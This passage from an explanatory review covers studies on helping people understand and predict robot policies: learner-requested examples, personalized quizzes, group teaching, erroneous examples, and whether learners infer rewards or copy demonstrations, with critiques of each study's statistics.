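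The mixture led to better predictions than program-chosen examples for all three robots. The gap was widest for the recycling robot (90% against 68%), but only eight people used each method with each robot. Across all three robots, the method had no significant effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or on the ranking of goals (p = 0.22). People who only requested examples did about as well as those with the mixture, so there is little sign that the program's examples added anything.

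The comparison is also weak because the program-chosen lessons used the 2019 method by Sandy Huang and colleagues, while the mixture used AI Teacher. Even a reliable gap between them could have come from the difference in programs rather than from the requests.

The questions covered new situations, since participants could see only a small fraction of the 80,000 states in 25 examples. But the doors and landmarks never moved, so participants did not have to predict the robot's behavior in a new building. They also only had to learn a list of priorities, which is simpler than learning how many extra steps the robot would take to avoid a patch of mud.

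Three-quarters of the participants said they wanted both kinds of example and control over the proportions. One admitted that it would be easy to run through the program's examples without paying attention if there were nothing to interact with.

### What a request reveals

A test answer shows which route the learner thinks is most likely, but not how sure they are. Two people may both predict that the delivery robot will walk around a patch of mud, even if one is certain and the other is almost guessing.

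A learner's request can show what the learner is unsure about. Suppose a learner has seen the robot take a two-step detour around one patch of mud, and then builds a scene with one patch and a ten-step detour and asks for the robot's route. The learner probably has two ideas in mind, such as "it always avoids mud" and "it avoids mud when the detour is short". Both ideas predict the detour the learner has already seen, but they predict different routes in the new scene, so the robot's answer will show which one to reject. A program could use the request as evidence that the learner is considering values of the mud penalty m both above and below ten steps.

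AI Teacher answered learners' requests but did not use them to choose its own examples, which were the same for everyone, as the researchers acknowledged in later work. Requests are also less certain evidence of what a learner understands than test answers, because people sometimes ask about a scene out of curiosity or to confirm what they already believe.

The larger problem is that people do not ask about mistakes they are unaware of. Someone who is certain the robot never crosses mud has no reason to build a muddy scene with a long detour. Qian and Unhelkar keep some program-chosen examples for this reason. Such examples should therefore matter most for robots that behave in unexpected ways, though the study was too small to test this.

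### Quizzes that choose the next example

A program can also ask questions to find out what the learner is unsure about. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar) describes Personalized Policy Summarization, a four-step method that starts from a list of policies the learner might expect.

1. Ask the learner what the robot will do in a few scenes, choosing scenes where the answers will best distinguish the policies on the list.
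2. After each quiz, find the one policy that best explains all the answers, and move the estimate of the learner's belief toward it. With the setting in the paper, the new estimate is two-thirds of the old one plus one-third for that policy.
3. Estimate how well the learner understands examples, using the share of quiz questions they have answered correctly so far.
4. Show the example that should do most to raise the learner's belief in the robot's true policy.

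If the list has 32 policies, all rated equally likely at the start, three quizzes that all point to the same policy raise that policy's estimated probability from 3% to about 71%.

Step 3 deals with a weakness of Lee and colleagues' particle filter, which makes the same update whether or not the learner understood the demonstration. If two policies seem equally likely and an example rules out the wrong one, the program raises the probability of the right policy to 95% for a learner with a comprehension score of 0.9, but only to 75% for one with a score of 0.5. However, the score measures what people know about the robot rather than how well they understand examples. A newcomer with a mistaken first idea will fail the early questions and seem to have trouble understanding examples.

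To check the estimates, the researchers told 33 people online what each robot was trying to do, without giving the program this information, and gave them three quizzes of four questions. For the rescue robot, the program picked out the policy people had been told about in 12 cases and a nearly identical one in 7. For the navigation robot, the figures were 2 and 12. These results may understate the method's accuracy, because many people's answers did not match the description. They got about six of the 12 navigation questions right, so, as in Lee's experiment with stated weights, knowing the robot's goal was not enough for people to predict what it would do.

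The main trial compared personalized examples with generic ones. Thirty students, 15 in each group, first learned one policy for each robot. The researchers then announced a software update that might have changed the robot's behavior, and everyone saw six more examples, with two short quizzes in between. The program used the quiz answers to choose the examples for one group but not the other.

This design comes closer to isolating the effect of tailoring than the 2024 trial of the full loop, because both groups had the same number of examples and quizzes and neither saw the correct answers. On the robots' goals, students with personalized examples scored 86% against the other group's 71% for the navigation robot, and 88% against 77% for the rescue robot. They also predicted actions better, but the paper gives exact scores only for the goals and reports no p-values for goals or actions. The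 percentages fit groups of 13 better than groups of 15, which suggests that some scores are missing. For each robot, the gain on goals was less than one extra correct item per person.

The result is encouraging for tailoring, but the software update probably favored it. Everyone had just learned the old behavior, so the program had definite beliefs to detect and correct, which a complete newcomer may not have.

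### A physical robot and a shoe

In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) let 24 people request as many examples as they liked of a mobile robot's behavior. The robot sorted blocks from a table into two bins, picking up tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green ones. Half of the participants learned from a simulation only, and half from the simulation and the physical robot. Unlike the simulated robot, the physical one can misread its surroundings.

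| | Simulation only | Simulation and physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average learning time | 3.4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Average number of examples | 46.5 | 63.9 |
| Correct in ordinary scenes | 97% | 100% |
| Correct in unexpected scenes | 75% | 81% |

The unexpected scenes included unfamiliar objects, two objects in one spot, and changed room lighting. Participants who learned with the physical robot gave about one more correct answer out of 15, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.20), although they spent four times as long learning. The researchers suggest that people in both groups guessed correctly that the robot would ignore objects it did not recognize.

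Nearly all participants could predict what the robot would do in new arrangements of ordinary blocks after seeing fewer than 0.1% of them. This is a good result for learning from examples, but the study had no comparison group that went without a lesson, and the reward was a ranking of four kinds of block. A harder reward would show more clearly how much people can learn by making requests.

Some participants' questions showed doubt about what the robot could recognize, rather than what it valued. One put a green pack of gum on the table to see whether the robot would treat it as a green block, and another put down a shoe. The particle filter tracks only reward weights, so it cannot represent that doubt.

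Recent research on richer tasks has also moved away from demonstrations. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, used a language model to write summaries of an agent's policy. In a large user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to explanations based on demonstrations. That figure doesn't measure whether people could predict the agent in new situations. People's preferences don't always match how well they predict, as Amitai and colleagues found with their participants.

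### One lesson for a whole team

Requests and quizzes adapt a lesson to one person, but a team that watches together has to learn from the same examples. Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, describe an emergency crew that must build shelters after an earthquake and has little time to learn how its delivery robot behaves. The robot avoids rubble and sometimes stops to recharge. The crew includes both professionals and volunteers, so a demonstration that is obvious to some may confuse others.

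The program could keep a separate particle filter for each person and choose demonstrations for whoever knows least or whoever knows most. It could also combine the team's answers into one estimate, either of what everyone on the team believes (the common belief) or of what at least one person believes (the joint belief).

Suppose three people take a test in the mud world, where the direct route crosses two patches of mud and the detour takes four extra steps. Two correctly send the robot around the mud, which implies that m is at least 2. The third sends it through, which implies that m is at most 2. The table uses the multipliers from the earlier particle filter example.

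| Possible mud penalty m | Two people who went around | One person who went through | Common belief (all three multiplied) | Joint belief (largest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 each | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

If both penalties were equally likely before the test, the common belief now gives the true value of 3 a probability of 73%. The joint belief stays at 50% for each penalty, because each has support from someone on the team. It therefore covers a wider range of possible mistakes, and a program that uses it searches for demonstrations that would correct all of them.

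The common belief can disadvantage learners who are struggling. When the team's answers have no overlap, the program leaves out whoever disagrees with the majority, and that person may be the one who most needs a different demonstration.

### What the simulated teams learned

*Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) compared these strategies only in simulation, on 300 teams of three. Each simulated learner was a particle filter, with a setting for how strongly it drew the right conclusion from a demonstration. Using data from an earlier study of people by Lee and colleagues, the researchers estimated this setting at about 0.70 for novices and 0.81 for proficient learners. The setting rose after feedback, and rose more when the learner had been wrong.

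All three members of a team saw the same demonstrations and took the same tests. The team moved on to the next constraint only when every member had learned the current one. The researchers counted rounds of teaching and measured how much of each learner's belief lay within the robot's behavior equivalence class.

Teaching the team together took 7.7 rounds on average, compared with 17.1 for teaching the members one after another. The researchers expected individual lessons to produce more knowledge, but the averages were 0.59 for individual lessons and 0.64 for group lessons, and the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that people taught individually got fewer than six rounds each on average, while every member of a group got all of the group's rounds. The quicker learners got extra practice while they waited for the slowest.

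The four group strategies did not differ significantly in the number of rounds (p = 0.74) or the average knowledge (p = 0.16). However, all-novice teams learned more when the program aimed at one individual's belief, and all-proficient teams learned more when it aimed at the team's combined belief. Mixed teams showed the same tendency, but not significantly.

Jayaraman and colleagues also describe a trade-off between consistent teaching time and even knowledge across teams. With a combined belief, teaching took a similar time whatever the mix of abilities, but some kinds of team ended up knowing much more than others. With individual beliefs, knowledge was more even but teaching time varied more. The combined belief might therefore suit training that has to fit into a fixed half hour, while individual beliefs might suit training that has to bring every team to a similar standard.

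This evenness is between teams, since the study scored each team by its average. An average of 0.64 could mean that all three members scored 0.64, or that two scored 0.9 and one scored 0.12. The second team could be much more dangerous in an emergency, because the person who misunderstands the robot may be the one in its way.

The simulation also made teaching easier than it would be with people, because the simulated learners updated their beliefs by nearly the same rules that the program used to track them. None of them copied routes or had the wrong features in mind. The researchers tested only one small delivery world, and the learners could not talk to one another. In a real crew, someone who understood the robot could explain it to the others, which might make the choice of demonstrations less important, but a confident member with a wrong idea could also spread it. The 2023 paper proposed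 an online study with human groups, and the 2024 paper still listed one as future work.

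## Incorrect demonstrations and learners' own explanations (2025–2026)

In Lee and colleagues' lessons, learners saw a wrong route only if they had traced it themselves. Mathematics teachers sometimes give students what education researchers call an erroneous example, a problem containing another person's mistake for them to explain and correct. Narayan tried this with robot routes in a thesis dated May 2025 that appeared online in August 2026, and also asked learners to explain their own predictions. The explanations give some evidence on whether people infer a robot's reward from watching it or copy what they have seen.

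### What students gain from explaining mistakes

Children learning decimals often think a number with more digits is larger, so they rank 0.34 above 0.9. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) taught decimals to 208 middle school students. One group found, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, which reflected common misconceptions. The other group solved corresponding problems and got feedback.

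The groups did not differ significantly right after the lesson. A week later, the students who had corrected errors were ahead by d = 0.62, meaning their average student scored higher than about 73% of the other group. They were also better at judging which of their answers were right, although they liked the materials less. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the study with 390 students and again found the benefit only on the delayed test.

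One explanation for the delay is that students have to keep the right method in mind while finding, explaining and fixing the wrong step, which may leave little capacity for anything else during the lesson. The benefit may come later, when the old misconception would otherwise return.

The average gain across many studies is much smaller. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problems. The average gain was 0.136 on a scale much like d, which puts the average student above about 55% of the comparison group. Erroneous examples worked better when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

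Researchers disagree about who benefits from erroneous examples. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that found gains only among students who already knew the subject fairly well. In one of these, university students with little background learned from errors in probability problems only when the materials highlighted the errors. Adams and colleagues found gains among both weaker and stronger students. In Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues' own experiment, 75 undergraduates practiced fractions with a computer tutor, and adding erroneous examples made no significant difference.

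Self-explanation, or putting one's reasoning into words, may help even when there is no error to correct. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues reported that prompting middle school students to explain science material as they studied it improved their understanding. Later researchers asked medical students for explanations during study or tests. These studies mostly let people answer in their own words, as Narayan did.

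### Three versions of the same test

All of Narayan's participants saw the same demonstrations and took the same tests in the delivery and skateboard worlds, using the fixed curriculum from the 2024 research. The three groups differed only in what each test during the lesson asked them to do:

- Predict: trace the robot's route in a new layout. This was the control group, with 14 people.
- Predict and explain: trace the route and write down the reasons for it (13 people).
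- Correct and explain: look at a wrong route, write down why it is wrong, then trace the right one and explain it (12 people).

Learners who traced a wrong route then saw it next to the robot's route. After the lesson, and again 24 to 36 hours later, everyone took a prediction test with no wrong routes or explanations.

Narayan chose the incorrect routes from the answers that participants in the earlier research had given on the same tests. If one route made up most of the wrong answers to a test, Narayan used that route. On other tests, several wrong routes reflected the same mistaken belief. In one delivery scene, some people took one path through the mud and others took a different path with the same number of steps and mud patches. Both paths make sense only to someone who thinks that crossing a patch loses less reward than two steps. Together they made up most of the wrong answers, so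 the more common of the two could represent the mistake.

This is an easy way to find a foil that people actually have in mind. Horter and colleagues' contrast lesson, by comparison, used a wrong arm motion that hardly anyone had expected. The method assumes that a common wrong route comes from a mistaken belief about the weights, but people could also choose that route because the layout makes it easy to miscount steps.

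Showing a wrong route can also give away the answer. If the direct path crosses one patch of mud and the way around adds two steps, marking the direct path as wrong leaves only one sensible route, which the learner can trace without thinking about the penalty for mud. Having learners write an explanation should prevent this, but Narayan noticed that some people wrote very brief or even nonsensical answers. Feedback depended on the route, so someone who traced the right route for the wrong reason received no correction.

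Control participants who made a mistake saw their own wrong route beside the right one, so the third group differed from the control group mainly in seeing a common mistake before answering and having to write about it.

### None of the six predictions held

Narayan predicted that the group correcting wrong routes would score highest on each measure in the table (lowest for regret) and that the control group would score lowest (highest for regret). The p-values are from tests for any difference among the three groups.

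| Measure | p-value |
|---|---|
| Correct routes right after the lesson | 0.528 |
| Correct routes a day or so later | 0.873 |
| Regret right after the lesson | 0.695 |
| Regret a day or so later | 0.927 |
| Change in correct routes between the two tests | 0.590 |
| Change in regret between the two tests | 0.234 |
| How much people felt each test helped them understand | 0.252 |
| How taxing they found the lesson | 0.352 |

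The claim about memory is based on the two rows about change. On average, both groups that wrote explanations got slightly more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer. Regret fell most in the group that predicted and explained, and rose in the control group. If the three kinds of test were equally good, differences at least this large in the change in correct routes would occur by chance about 59% of the time.

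Narayan writes in the abstract that the findings suggest that seeing incorrect demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning "improves retention of the policy over time". The discussion more carefully describes the changes as trends, which is all the data support.

The thesis also misprints some degrees of freedom. It gives F(1, 39) for the first test and F(1, 30) for the second. With 39 people in three groups, the first should be F(2, 36), and the second should be F(2, 27). Recalculating with the correct values reproduces the printed p-values, so the mistake seems to be in the labels, not the analysis. For the change in correct routes, the printed degrees of freedom would have given a p-value of about 0.47 instead of 0.59, and neither is significant.

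Dropout is a more serious problem. Only 30 of the 39 people came back for the second test, and the losses were uneven.

| Group | Took the first test | Came back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| Predict and explain | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Correct and explain | 12 | 10 | 83% |

The group whose regret fell the most also lost the most people. If those who left found the lesson confusing, the eight who returned were probably the ones most likely to remember it. If the reported averages include people who took only the first test, dropout alone could have produced the improvement.

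Nobody received more teaching between the two tests, so it is also odd that any group improved. The first test may have served as practice, or the second may have been easier, but neither would explain a difference between groups. Many people did well on the first test in the delivery world and had little room to improve, while many did badly in the skateboard world and had little room to get worse. Narayan suggests that this may have hidden differences between the two worlds on the second test. It could also have hidden differences between the groups.

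The study was too small to settle the question. If the true benefit of correcting wrong routes were as large as the 0.62 that Adams and colleagues found, a study with groups of 10 and 12 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target, would take about 40 people per group, which is also the figure Narayan gives from classroom research. If the benefit were closer to Alemdag and colleagues' average of 0.136, it would take about 850 per group.

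The delay may also have been too short. Adams and colleagues tested students after a week, and Roediger and Karpicke found a clear advantage for practice tests after two days. Narayan suggests adding more delayed tests, and notes that long-term memory of a robot's policy may matter more to a surgeon who works with the robot than to a pedestrian who passes a delivery robot.

People who corrected wrong routes did not rate the tests as more helpful. In Narayan's pilot sessions, people tended to rate a test as informative when it confirmed what they already thought, and a wrong route often contradicts it. Low ratings are therefore weak evidence against the method, especially since Adams and colleagues' students learned more from the materials they liked less. Those students also judged their own answers more accurately, which would help people who overestimate how well they understand a robot.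 Narayan didn't ask participants how confident they were in their test answers, so the study can't show whether the wrong routes had this effect.

Teaching people how to explain an error might help as well. *Learning from errors?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) followed medical students who worked through errors in statistics. Between a mid-term and a final exam, scores fell by 1.7 points among students without training in how to do this and by 0.5 points among those with training. The trained students were already nearly four points ahead at the mid-term, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A short lesson in what a good explanation looks like might still reduce the number of nonsensical answers.

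### Do learners infer the reward or copy the robot?

The written explanations also let Narayan check an assumption behind most of the teaching methods, that people learn from a robot roughly as an IRL program does. Two people sorted the 363 explanations from the second and third groups into five kinds:

- Inferring rewards: the explanation mentions features and what they cost or earn. One participant wrote of "testing my theory of green's value".
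- Copying: the explanation refers to earlier examples, as in "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."
- Restating the task, such as dropping the circle at the gray square.
- Remarks about being confused or confident.
- Anything else.

The two coders both labeled 72 of the explanations and agreed on 78% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are usable, but more than one in five could change with a different reader.

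Narayan then classified each of the 25 people by the kind of explanation they gave most often. Fifteen mostly talked about rewards, four restated the task, three commented on their own understanding, two described copying, and one was unclassifiable. The people who mostly talked about rewards did better than the others on both tests, in both correct routes and regret, except that the unclassifiable person matched or beat them on some measures.

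Narayan takes this as support for modeling learners with IRL. The result does show that people often talk about rewards, but the comparison with copying is based on two people. Another eight people explained little about how they reached their answers. The better scores may also be due to carefulness, since careful people would both predict well and write fuller explanations. Narayan raises a similar possibility, that people who naturally reason in terms of rewards are better at the task, and says that, if so, researchers should encourage everyone to reason that way.

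Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in optional comments from participants in their 2021 studies. Two coders sorted the comments and agreed on 79% of the labels (kappa = 0.64). One counted 25 comments about inferring rewards, seven about copying and 15 that were unclear, and the other counted 27, nine and 11. The 47 comments came from studies with 162 participants, and people who volunteer a comment may think harder than those who don't. Narayan avoided this problem by requiring explanations.

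In 2021, 32% of comments in the first study, where people watched two or three demonstrations per world, were about inferring rewards, compared with 68% in the second, where they watched five. Lee and colleagues suggest, as Lage and colleagues had, that people are more likely to copy when a task is unfamiliar. If so, a longer lesson might change how people learn as well as how much. But judging by the percentages, only about 17 of the comments came from the first study. Of the 15 people who left more than one comment, both coders agreed that eight reasoned in the same way throughout and that four changed.

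Both studies probably overstate how often people infer rewards on their own. Lee and colleagues point out that their tutorials named each world's features and explained that a score depends on how the robot weighs them, which may have prompted participants to look for the weights. Narayan's questions may have had a similar effect. People who are asked why a route is wrong will tend to mention something that lowers its score, even if they noticed the error only because the route didn't look like the demonstrations.

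The two kinds of explanation are also hard to tell apart. In 2021, one participant wrote that yellow squares should be avoided if possible and might cost two points, which counted as inferring rewards. Another wrote that yellow tiles seemed to be something to avoid, but not always, which counted as copying. The second person had noticed that the robot makes a trade-off but had not yet worked out what it was. Learners can also mention costs and get them wrong. In the 2024 trial, nearly half of the participants could not correctly state which features gained points and which lost them.

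### Testing how people reason without asking them

A test could distinguish the two approaches by using layouts where they lead to different routes. Suppose a learner has watched the two mud demonstrations, in which the robot takes a two-step detour around one patch but not a four-step one. The learner then predicts the robot's route in two new layouts, each with two patches on the direct path.

| New layout | Someone who weighs mud against steps | Someone who copies the closest demonstration | Someone who thinks "avoid mud if there is a lot of it" |
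|---|---|---|---|
| Way around adds 4 steps | Around | Through | Around |
| Way around adds 8 steps | Through | Through | Around |

The demonstrations imply that the robot's reward penalizes two patches of mud as much as some number of steps between four and eight. With any value in that range, a person who weighs mud against steps will go around in the first layout and through in the second, as the robot does. A person who copies the most similar demonstration would go through in both layouts, because the robot went through in that demonstration. Apart from lucky guesses, only weighing mud against steps gets both layouts right.

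Researchers could give these tests to people who have written explanations and people who haven't, to find out whether being asked to explain changes how people reason or only how they describe their reasoning. Narayan's control group wrote nothing, so the study doesn't show how they reasoned. A fixed curriculum like Narayan's suits these tests well because everyone has seen the same demonstrations and researchers know in advance which route someone copying them would choose.
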